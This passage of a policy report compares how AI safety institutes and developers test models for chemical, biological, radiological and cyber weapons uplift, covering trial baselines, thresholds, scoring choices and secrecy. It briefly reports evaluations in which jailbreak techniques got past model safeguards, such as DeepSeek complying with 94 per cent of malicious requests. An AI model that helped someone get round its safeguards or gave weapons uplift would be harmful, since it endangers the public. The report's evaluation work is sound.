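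Keeping an old baseline causes the opposite error. If A measured its internet-only group in 2025 and compares every later model with that figure, it will credit new models with gains that people could already get elsewhere. The internet-only baseline is also becoming artificial. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search results, and Zhang and colleagues told their comparison group to use a search setting that omits them. Few real attackers would avoid these summaries, so the internet-only group increasingly represents how people worked a few years ago.

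Participants also change. People who have used AI every day for a year will get more out of the same model than they did before, so A's trial from last spring might give a different result if A repeated it exactly today. Models can change while a trial is running. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the Boston trial, and the model group received both. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed a model refusing more requests though its name had not changed. A trial that runs for several months may therefore measure the effect of a changing service.

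To limit drift, an institute could include one fixed open-weight model in every trial, since nobody can update the institute's stored copy. It could then report each new model's uplift over the internet, over the best free model and over the fixed model. In the table above, the new model's uplift over the internet is 10 points, of which the free model already gives 8 and the new model adds 2. B could use whichever figure its law requires.

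Baselines and uplift can differ between countries at the same time. Suppose A's trial is in English and finds success rates of 20 per cent with the internet and 30 per cent with the model, an uplift of 10 points. In B, fewer laboratory guides exist in the national language, and only 8 per cent of novices succeed with the internet. If the model works well in that language and 24 per cent succeed with it, the uplift is 16 points and success triples. If the model makes more mistakes in that language and only 12 per cent succeed, the uplift is 4 points. Evaluators could not tell from A's result alone which case applies. Differences in schooling can also change both the baseline and the uplift. A model that is free in A may be unavailable or costly in B, so a baseline of "freely available" tools can differ between the two countries.

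There is little direct evidence on these differences. The Boston trial required enough English to follow written protocols, and 14 of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worked at American institutions. B could begin with a light test by running only the internet group, with its own recruits, on A's task, which needs no access to the model. If the success rate is close to A's, A's result probably carries over better, though B would still not know how the model performs in its language. According to AISI's summary, the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start with light tests and go deeper where those show a signal.

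### RAND's suggestions

RAND has worked on the quality of these trials more than most organisations. Its *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), on general-purpose AI, is meant to help evaluators achieve internal validity (the model itself caused the difference), external validity (the result holds outside the trial) and reproducibility. It groups its suggestions by stage, from design through implementation and execution to documentation. RAND wrote it partly for developers that must test their models under the EU's AI Act, and described it as a preliminary contribution to a young field.

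Paskov and colleagues' interviewees later suggested remedies from their own experience, several of which would make it easier to compare trials between states:

- Organisations could build shared libraries of tasks, so that each one does not bear the full cost of designing them.
- Researchers could agree on standard baselines for common settings and say which tool or way of working the model replaces.
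- They could measure participants' skill with AI when recruiting, balance it across the groups and train everyone.
- Developers could guarantee a fixed, labelled version of the model for the whole trial.
- Researchers could block AI tools on the comparison group's devices, schedule the groups separately and offer an amnesty afterwards to people who admit to breaking the rules.

Shared tasks would help recognition most, because two institutes could then compare their internet groups directly. But Paskov and colleagues warn that researchers may converge on whatever is easy to measure. Sharing weapons tasks also carries the risks of leaks and gaming described earlier.

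One interviewee recommended using staggered product launches as natural experiments, comparing people who get a tool early with those who get it later. This works for office software but suits weapons trials less well, because very few customers are trying to build a weapon and waiting for those who are would be dangerous. AI agents could stand in for participants in a pilot to find badly designed tasks cheaply, although they may behave differently from people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines, each with a rationale, instructions and evidence. An institute could use them as a checklist when it reports a trial to another state.

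### What two trials must share

Two trials can differ in many details and still support the same conclusion, as long as B can see the differences and judge their effect. But a few features have to match, because B could not correct for differences in them even if they were fully reported.

| Part of the trial | Must match | May differ if reported |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Level of skill, by rules an outsider can check | Country, language, field of study, pay |
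| Model | Version, safeguards and tools | Interface |
| Baseline | At least one comparison group with the same tools | Extra comparison groups |
| Assignment | Random, with checks for secret AI use | Method of randomising |
| Training | Same for both groups within a trial | Length and content |
| Task | Weapon class and stage, and similar difficulty for the baseline group | Organism, equipment, wording |
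| Time | Results at one common point | Total length |
| Grading | Rule for success, and graders who don't know the groups | Number and background of graders |
| Main outcome | Same outcome, fixed before the trial | Further outcomes |
| Size | None, if the interval is narrow enough for B's purpose | Number of participants |

The baseline row matters most and is probably the easiest to satisfy. If A compares a new model with the internet and B compares it with a free model, adding one group to either trial would give them a shared baseline. Task difficulty is harder to match, because two tasks with similar written descriptions may differ greatly in difficulty in the lab. The best available check is the success rate of the internet group. If 6 per cent of A's internet group succeed and 55 per cent of B's do, the difference in uplift between the trials is weak evidence about the model.

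Published accounts often leave out what B would need to fill in such a table. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that developers' reports frequently omit whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan. A could spare B much of this guesswork by sharing how many people in each group reached each step, and on what dates. These counts need not contain instructions or answers, and B could use them to recalculate the uplift at the time it prefers or for an outcome that A did not choose.

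## Matching the thresholds that turn results into findings

Two states can run matching trials, get the same results and still publish opposite findings. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices complete a task with the internet alone and 15 per cent complete it with the model. State A's threshold is at least a doubling of the success rate. The rate has tripled, so A finds that the model crosses the threshold. State B's threshold is a rise of at least 20 percentage points. The rate has risen by only 10, so B finds that the model does not cross it.

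More data would not make A and B agree. With 600 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2.0 to 4.5 for the ratio and from about 7 to 13 points for the difference. A could be confident that the rate had at least doubled, while B could be just as confident that it had risen by less than 20 points.

Neither rule is always the more cautious:

| Success without model | Success with model | Doubled? | Up 20 points? |
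|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | No | No |
| 5% | 15% | Yes | No |
| 15% | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 75% | No | Yes |

If the baseline is below 20 per cent, a success rate can double without rising by 20 points, so A flags more models. Above 20 per cent, B flags more. The states may not know in advance which case applies. The Boston laboratory trial was planned for a baseline of 18.8 per cent, at which the model group would have needed 37.6 per cent to meet A's rule and 38.8 per cent to meet B's. The actual baseline was 6.6 per cent, which lowered those thresholds to 13.2 and 26.6 per cent.

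### Scores, uplift and risk

A and B both use uplift thresholds, but institutes and developers also set thresholds for test scores and for risk:

- A score threshold is a mark on a test, such as 80 per cent on a set of questions about hazardous biology.
- An uplift threshold is a gap between people with the model and people without it, such as a doubling of the success rate.
- A risk threshold is a level of expected harm to society, such as one extra mass-casualty attack every hundred years.

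Governments care most about risk, but they cannot measure it directly. They have to infer how much a model with a given score would help people, and how many extra attacks that help would lead to.

Institutes can at least test whether scores predict uplift by running trials on models whose scores they know. The results so far are discouraging, since novices in Boston gained little from models that had outscored virologists on written questions. A score threshold can still work as an early warning if the institute sets it low enough. But few trials are available to calibrate it, and those used older models.

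A score also depends on how the institute counts refusals. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes the tests of GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists that OpenAI released on 30 October. The model answered 78.3 per cent of the questions in a biological risk test correctly, just under OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide, the score rose to 85.0. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, has the same weights but refuses more questions, and it scored 63.3 per cent before adjustment. An institute that tested Astra without correcting for refusals could therefore clear the same weights that OpenAI flags.

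OpenAI kept GPT-Rosalind-6 in its High category for biological and chemical risk because the adjusted results passed the thresholds on three of four tests. A state that required all four would not have put the model in that category.

The step from uplift to risk is the weakest because no trial can test it. Suppose success in the trial means success in an attack, and the model again raises the success rate from 5 to 15 per cent. If three people a year attempt an attack, the model adds about one successful attack every three years. If one person tries every ten years, it adds one a century. A and B could agree on the uplift but differ thirtyfold on the risk if they disagree about how many people would try. The model might also encourage more people to try, or the police might stop most of them.

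History is a poor guide to where to set the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues cite a database with 89 biological plots in which the plotters apparently intended to release an agent. Someone used the agent in 23 of them, and none caused 100 or more casualties.

### Amazon's thresholds for CBRN uplift

Gupta and colleagues' July 2026 study is the most detailed public example of a developer using thresholds to turn trial results into findings. They tested an unreleased model on 527 people with limited technical training. Participants had six hours to plan an attack or, in the nuclear scenario, how to obtain and smuggle weapons material.

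One group planned with the model and another with only a search engine. A third group planned with the search engine on the first day and spent four hours on the second day revising its plans with the model. This let the researchers measure generative uplift, when the model helps someone write a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift, when it helps improve an existing plan. Between four and six experts scored each plan.

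To count as material uplift, a gain on at least one measure had to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, after correction for multiple comparisons, and equal to at least a tenth of the scale. Both conditions had to hold for generative and revisionist uplift. On the eleven-point scales, a tenth is one point. On the probability scales it is 10 percentage points, so a model that raised a plan's estimated chance of success from 2 to 11 per cent would not qualify, even though the chance had risen more than fivefold.

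The researchers also set supporting thresholds, which they applied only to work done with the model:

| Measure (threshold) | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Work rated expert-level (10%) | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Plans with technical instruction from the model (70%) | 97.8% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon or material | 11% (threshold 55%) | 7% (26%) | 23% (7%) | 8% (17%) |
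| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% (threshold 3%) | 2.6% (4%) | 21% (2%) | Not assessed |

Because the model passed the expert-level threshold in every domain, Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a basic ability of such models and does not distinguish one domain from another. Their test for technical instruction is especially easy to pass. A reply needs only one instructional word, such as "steps", and one technical word, such as "gram", so almost any useful conversation about chemistry would qualify.

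The last two thresholds come from the success rates of past plots, so they differ widely between domains. People used the agent in 214 of 387 chemical plots but in 3 of 42 radiological ones. The radiological plans therefore passed with an estimated 23 per cent chance of delivery, which would have been far too low to pass in the chemical domain. These thresholds also do not measure uplift, because the researchers did not compare the estimates with estimates for plans written without the model.

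Small scoring choices also mattered. Technical experts put the chance of mass casualties from the biological plans at 2.6 per cent, while experts on terrorist operations put it at 19.6 per cent. The researchers used the lower figure, which was under the 4 per cent threshold. The average of the two, about 11 per cent, would have exceeded it.

B should notice a flaw in the revisionist comparison. The group that revised its plans had four extra hours as well as the model, and no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. This could not produce a finding of material uplift by itself, because the rule also required generative uplift. But the researchers found revisionist uplift in the operational parts of the chemical plans, and the extra time could explain some of that gain.

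Gupta and colleagues recommend separating preliminary screening signals from confirmed determinations of risk, but they don't always do so themselves. Their summary describes the radiological uplift as confirmed, while their results describe it as a signal that calls for safeguards and retesting. Amazon then trained the model against the uplift it had found, updated its content filters and ran the tests again, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The radiological finding therefore applies to a version without those safeguards, and B should not apply it to the product that Amazon released.

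Screening can save states money, but it cannot catch dangerous models that the later trial misses. Suppose a screening test misses 2 per cent of dangerous models and the later trial misses 20 per cent of the rest. Together they miss about 22 per cent. The screening threshold should therefore be low, so that screening rules out few dangerous models before the trial. If A flags a model after screening only, B should treat the flag as a reason to test further.

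### How developers word their thresholds

States often test models against developers' own thresholds, which also affect how companies comply with the law. For example, OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework is the foundation for the document explaining how its practices fit California's AI law and the EU's code of practice.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High and a Critical threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known types of weapon, often called CB-1, and another for novel weapons, called CB-2.

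| Threshold | Who or what could do it | What they could do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | People with a basic technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or the model working with laboratory equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a threat without human help | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and deploy them | Not stated |
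| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a novel weapon without a world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

High and CB-1 look alike, but CB-1 includes deploying the weapon, so a model that helped a novice make an agent but not spread it might cross only High. The wording is also vague. OpenAI refers to "meaningful" assistance and Anthropic to systems that "significantly help", and neither gives a number. One critic's forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that High could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

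OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem of a baseline that rises with each release, but it is hard to reproduce in a trial. An institute that gives its comparison group today's free AI models measures uplift over those models instead, so it could find little uplift from a model that crosses OpenAI's High threshold.

OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological capabilities as a research category and sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. If A used only OpenAI's thresholds, it would have had none for the radiological domain, the one in which Amazon found material uplift.

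Developers also change the wording of their thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons to track the threat more closely. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. But a model that gave such a team some help might have met the old wording without being able to replace a leading specialist. In August, Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework. So when A reports that a model is below High or CB-2, it needs to give the versions of both the threshold and the model.

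### Why thresholds are political

Evidence can show how likely a model is to be dangerous, but it cannot show how much danger a country should accept. Suppose a government thinks that clearing a dangerous model is r times as costly as blocking a safe one, and that the model has a probability P of being dangerous. Clearing the model has an expected cost of P × r, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − P. Blocking is the better choice when

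P > 1 / (1 + r).

If a government thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless block, it should block a model once P, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 1 per cent. If it thinks a missed danger is only 9 times as bad, it should wait until P exceeds 10 per cent. The two governments would make opposite decisions about a model with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, even if both read the evidence correctly. A country with a large biotechnology industry may lose more from blocking a model, while one with a weak health system may suffer more from an attack.

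Governments also have to decide how much harm counts. Amazon's attack scenarios started at 100 casualties. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's definition for novel weapons covers events at least as bad as COVID-19. A government worried about attacks causing 100 casualties could not rely on a finding that a model falls short of OpenAI's or Anthropic's definition.

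Deciding how much to test also involves a judgement about the burden of testing. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises research by some of its staff, writing in a personal capacity, on how EU law's principle of proportionality applies to AI evaluations. They would check whether a test gives enough information about a risk, whether a less burdensome test would give as much, and whether the information is worth the burden. On that reasoning, B would struggle to justify repeating A's trial if A's data already answered B's question.

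### Recognising the measurement but not the finding

If thresholds are political, A and B do not need the same one. B could accept A's measurements and apply its own threshold, much as countries accept each other's chemical safety data but interpret it themselves. In the example that opened this section, A would send B the size of each group and how many people in it succeeded. B would calculate a rise of 10 points and clear the model, while A would still flag it, and each finding would be correct under that state's rule.

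B needs the numbers because it often can't learn enough from A's finding alone. If A reports only that a model did not raise success by 20 percentage points, the result could be a rise from 5 to 15 per cent or no rise at all. Sometimes B can still draw a conclusion. If both states use ratios, and A flags models that multiply success by at least 1.5 while B flags only those that at least double it, a model that A clears is also below B's threshold, but a model that A flags could be above or below it.

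This division of labour has a limit, because a trial's size depends on the threshold its designers chose. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 25 per cent, a trial needs about 50 people in each group. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling from 5 to 10 per cent, it needs about 430. If A designed its trial to detect a 20-point rise, B could apply its own doubling rule to the data, but the result would usually be inconclusive. B should tell A its threshold before the trial starts, and perhaps pay for the extra participants.

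The clearest proposal for matching thresholds concerns Britain and the European Union. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the EU AI Office and UK AISI align how they set and measure risk thresholds so that each can recognise the other's risk measurements. Each side would still adapt its thresholds to its own priorities and tolerance for risk, choices the brief describes as political rather than scientific. It recommends that the two bodies research threshold methods together, meet regularly to interpret results, and perhaps begin with a memorandum of understanding.

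The idea suits weapons tests because the institutes could discuss how to set a threshold without revealing any dangerous questions or answers. But the brief does not explain how the alignment would work, and it calls for more detailed proposals. When the brief was written, the AI Office had not yet run any technical evaluations. The brief also says each side should separately run evaluations that need highly sensitive information. That would include many weapons tests, so the AI Office might have to accept British measurements without seeing all the information behind them.

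Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. It would benefit from facing one set of rules, but its concern is reasonable. If states can set any threshold, one could attract developers by choosing a threshold that no model would ever cross. Sharing measurements would at least let other governments see this happening.

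### Borderline results and precautionary findings

Real trials are usually too small to put a result clearly on one side of a threshold. If the groups in the opening example had 60 people each, with 3 successes in one and 9 in the other, the 95 per cent interval would run from just below zero to just above 20 points for the difference, and from about 0.9 to 10 for the ratio. A could not be confident that the success rate had doubled, and B could not rule out a 20-point rise, so both results would be inconclusive. The two states would disagree only if one of them treated an inconclusive result as a clearance.

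When the uncertainty interval around a test result includes the threshold, it would be better to report the result as inconclusive. An institute could report that a model crosses the threshold only if the whole interval lies above it, and that the model falls short of it only if the whole interval lies below. Each government could then decide how to act on an inconclusive result.

Developers already make findings of this kind. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. After more tests,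 it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold.

A company can also treat a model as though it had crossed a threshold without claiming that it has. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats three models as High for cyber and for biological and chemical risk, but states that none reaches High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had earlier treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High for biological and chemical risk in the same way, according to that model's system card.

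Precautionary findings are sensible when missing a danger would be very harmful and gathering more evidence would take weeks. They also let a developer add safeguards without first paying for a large trial. But another state can easily misread them. If B counts "treated as High" as proof of uplift, it may restrict a model on evidence that A considered incomplete. If B dismisses "cannot rule out" because uplift is unproven, it may clear a model like Astra 25 days before the developer concludes that it is dangerous.

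A precautionary finding is also less informative if A makes one for every new model. B could ask A which result was uncertain, how far the interval extended past the threshold and which further test would settle the question. B might be able to run that test itself. Until someone does, B could keep the safeguards that A's finding calls for and set a date to review them.

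## How far the institutes' published protocols diverge

Institutes publish only parts of their protocols, so a government comparing two institutes has incomplete information. The table shows what was public about weapons-uplift tests in late November 2026. "Not published" means that no public document gives the information. The institute may still have a detailed private rule, and two institutes marked "Not published" on the same item may have the same rule or different ones.

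| State | Threats covered | Elicitation | Human trials | Baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Biological, chemical, cyber | Checklist and studies of token budgets | Written and laboratory | Internet only; PhD-level experts for troubleshooting | Not published |
| United States | Cyber; chemistry in one benchmark | Draft guide for automated tests | Not published | Existing tools, in a draft guide for developers | Classified for cyber, otherwise not published |
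| European Union | CBRN and cyber | Developers must match what realistic attackers could do | One of several accepted methods | Left to developers | Set by each developer |
| China | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles, cyber | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published for weapons |
| Canada | CBRN and cyber | The Network's guide | Not published | Not published | Not published |
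| Singapore, Japan, South Korea | Not published | The Network's guide | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Britain, the United States and the EU belong to the Network, so its guide applies to their institutes too. The Chinese row covers only official documents.

### Differences of legal mandate

Some of these differences exist because governments have given their institutes different jobs. UK AISI runs tests itself on models that developers choose to share, and it cannot block a release. Its reports inform ministers and companies, so it does not need a pass mark.

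The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. The code's safety and security chapter covers CBRN risks, cyber risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It requires each developer to define its own risk tiers, so two companies can both comply while using different thresholds. A consortium is preparing CBRN risk models and thresholds that the AI Office could use as a common standard, but it has three years to finish.

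Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as NAAIMES points out. RAND's suggestions are meant to help evaluators achieve the same qualities. A developer that wanted to rely on a British trial could not show reproducibility from a published ratio of success rates alone, because another team would also need the recruitment rules, the tasks and the grading guide to repeat the trial.

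The United States has no comparable duty. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access to new models before release. Access lasts up to 30 days, or about 21 working days. This is close to the 20 business days that the EU's code describes as appropriate for most tests, but the American figure is a maximum.

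According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), a summary by the law firm McDermott, the order also gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. CAISI, the American member of the Network, is not among them, so an allied institute that works with it may be learning about methods that differ from those the government uses for its own decisions. The difference may be small, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials were expected to model the new process on evaluations already under way.

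China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. Under the standards committee's requirements, the chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in a bank of those it ought to refuse. These questions mostly concern banned content, such as calls for subversion or discrimination, so a pass is little evidence about weapons. The refusal rate also measures the chatbot's safeguards rather than the uplift the underlying model could provide.

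China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, warns that AI could greatly reduce the expertise that non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that it could help attackers find and exploit software flaws. This is close to the novice threat model that Western institutes use. But the framework is a list of risks and countermeasures, with no test protocol that a foreign institute could compare with its own.

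China also has no single testing institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of universities, laboratories and state research bodies, represents the country in international discussions. One member, Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published its own tests, with a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for risks it considers intolerable. A foreign government would have to ask whether those lines have any official standing before treating the laboratory's results as China's.

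The smaller programmes also differ in mandate. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on the developers of the largest models, whereas the institutes in Canada, Japan and Singapore mainly give advice. Singapore's best-known guidance, a starter kit from its media and technology regulator, is for businesses that build applications on language models. It is not a protocol for testing weapons uplift, though it can help an evaluator check an automated grader.

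### Differences of method

Britain has published more than any other government about tests with human participants. UK AISI has run written trials and laboratory work with novices, and it has compared models with internet search and human experts. In autumn 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. If the lab runs further trials, other governments will need to know how it recruits participants and what it gives the comparison group.

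The American documents concentrate on testing models without human participants. NIST AI 800-1 is a draft guide for developers on managing the misuse of powerful models. Its second draft, from January 2025, calls for developers to judge marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. That resembles a baseline, but developers still have to decide whether existing tools include last year's free AI models. NIST AI 800-2, also a draft, covers automated benchmarks. Neither guide sets a numerical threshold for when a model counts as dangerous.

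CAISSI's published evaluations of Chinese models show how it has tested in practice. In September 2025, CAISSI, then called CAISI, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks, including hacking tasks. When it used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

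The evaluation is strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker, but it does not measure uplift. It compared models with other models, so it cannot show how much better a person would do with DeepSeek than with the internet alone. The safeguard result also matters less because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and remove the safeguards.

#### The DualChem benchmark

The newest American test is DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISSI and released in October 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject. The test has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts curated the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them.

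Most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem's questions are ambiguous. For example, a question might concern a process that can make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. The models' severity ratings often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they had identified as having a possible harmful use.

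Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The reported results don't measure this, because they include no scores for novices. Copying every answer from the best model would raise a novice's score by only two points if novices could answer 65 per cent of the questions correctly with internet search, but by 47 points if they could answer only 20 per cent. In the second case, real novices would probably gain less than 47 points, because people often get less out of a model than it is capable of.

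Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but another state cannot inspect the questions or run the test itself. That state could ask CAISSI to run a model on DualChem and report the score. It would still have to trust that the questions match its own threat model.

With 600 questions, a score of 67 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about four points, so the benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones. FedScoop's account includes no threshold. Scale's head of policy said the government would have to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, which leaves it entirely to officials to decide what finding a score supports.

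#### What the Network agreed in July 2026

The Network's July 2026 guide is the nearest thing to a shared protocol. It builds on the American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which has therefore already shaped what the other members recommend. UK AISI and CAISSI have also written a joint paper on analysing test logs, and NAAIMES recommends it to evaluators.

The members agreed on many details of running an automated test. Evaluators should label each version of a test, keep full logs, run a small trial first and report the uncertainty of the result. If a language model grades the answers, evaluators should check a representative sample of its grades against human judgement. They should also look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online, and disable internet access where the task does not need it.

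These rules would make it much easier for B to check A's work. They do not ensure that A and B get the same score. For example, the guide lets evaluators choose how to combine several attempts at the same question, as long as they explain the choice. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, and each evaluator allows three independent attempts:

| Rule for counting a question | Score |
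|---|---|
| Average over the three attempts | 40% |
| Correct in at least two of the three | 35% |
| Correct in at least one of the three | 78% |

Each rule could be right for some purpose, and an institute could use any of them and still follow the guide. The choice of rule, like the number of attempts, should depend on the threat model.

The guide's scope is a bigger obstacle to recognition than its flexibility. Its authors chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run these first, and they wrote mainly for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. They set aside several kinds of work on which a weapons finding depends:

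| Out of scope | What this leaves open for weapons tests |
|---|---|
| Human uplift studies | How to recruit participants and choose a baseline |
| Safeguard testing | Whether refusals and filters hold up against a determined user |
| Agent tests | How to test models that carry out attacks over many steps |
| Expert assessment | How specialists should judge professional-level work |
| Propensity tests | How likely a model is to behave in a harmful way |
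| Building new tests | How to write weapons questions that no public benchmark contains |
| Interpreting results | Which score or uplift changes a finding |

NAAIMES refers readers to RAND for uplift studies and to NIST, METR and academic papers for agent tests, and it may cover these areas in later publications. For now, two members could follow the guide and still disagree about almost every step from a score to a finding. These gaps may remain partly because, while ten governments can agree fairly easily on how to keep logs, few have run an uplift trial, and a shared threshold would raise the political questions about acceptable risk discussed in the previous section.

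The institutes do not fully share a vocabulary. NIST AI 800-2 uses "performance optimisation" for what the Network calls capability elicitation, and NAAIMES warns that others often say "benchmark" where it says "evaluation". Both sides can easily resolve these differences once they notice them, but a difference over "uplift" would be more serious. FedScoop defines it as the help a model gives beyond the user's existing knowledge, so information the user could easily have found online would count as uplift.

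### Differences of secrecy

All institutes that test for weapons uplift have good reason to keep their questions secret, because publishing them would create the risks of misuse and contamination described earlier. Another state can manage without the questions if it knows the rest of the protocol, because it can still check the threat model, the baseline and the threshold.

The United States has gone further by withholding the rules of its testing framework, which the White House finalised by the beginning of August 2026. Herald Business' *White House finalizes AI security testing framework*, citing Reuters and Axios, described the framework as a cybersecurity regime for measuring models' hacking ability. The administration classified the performance benchmarks and threshold figures, and an official declined to explain how it would report results. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes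 AI framework, official says* confirmed that the framework was final, but the official it spoke to gave no details.

The framework was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model, and OpenAI announced that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A foreign government therefore knows the developer's finding about Astra but has no public US government finding to compare it with.

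The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under freedom-of-information law for documents on the US AI evaluation framework, and the government then released 132 pages, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement in September.

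There is a reasonable case for classifying a cyber threshold. A developer that knew the exact figure could tune its model to score just below it, and a rival government could learn which abilities the US government worries about most. These arguments apply much less to the framework's general method, such as whether evaluators switch safeguards off or how long they test. Secrecy also causes problems at home, where, Semafor noted, companies not briefed on the framework would struggle to decide whether to take part.

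It is unclear whether the framework covers biological or chemical weapons, since the press descriptions mention only hacking. CAISSI chose chemistry for DualChem and may do further work in private, so a gap in the framework would not mean that the United States does not test for these threats.

CAISSI's own output has also stopped. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the institute to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) confirmed that CAISSI was no longer publishing its research. DualChem is only a partial exception, since Scale announced it and evaluated the 30 models.

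The same article raises doubts about CAISSI's independence and resources. Two former officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the institute's findings, while others think closer contact could bring it more influence and money. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders could not easily detect a change without published reports. CAISSI's last permanent director resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is filling in.

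The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Delo reported higher figures, $15 million and almost $90 million. The funding gap may explain some of the difference in what the two institutes have published, particularly on expensive human trials.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, also withheld the prompts it used to get past the safeguards of four public AI services, and acknowledged that it ran too few trials for statistical significance.

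Differences in secrecy are harder to assess than differences in method or mandate, but they may be easier for the two states to remove. States that use different baselines need an extra comparison group to reconcile their results. If the only difference is that the United States has not told the United Kingdom its threshold, the two governments could resolve it quickly by sharing the threshold privately. Other states would still have to rely on a finding whose basis they could not see.

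### The American and Chinese plan to exchange practices

The United States and China have the fewest shared means of comparing tests, since China is not in the Network. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected them to begin by November.

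On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). This was the first sign that their talks might cover test protocols. AFP's preview in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, listed hacking and bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

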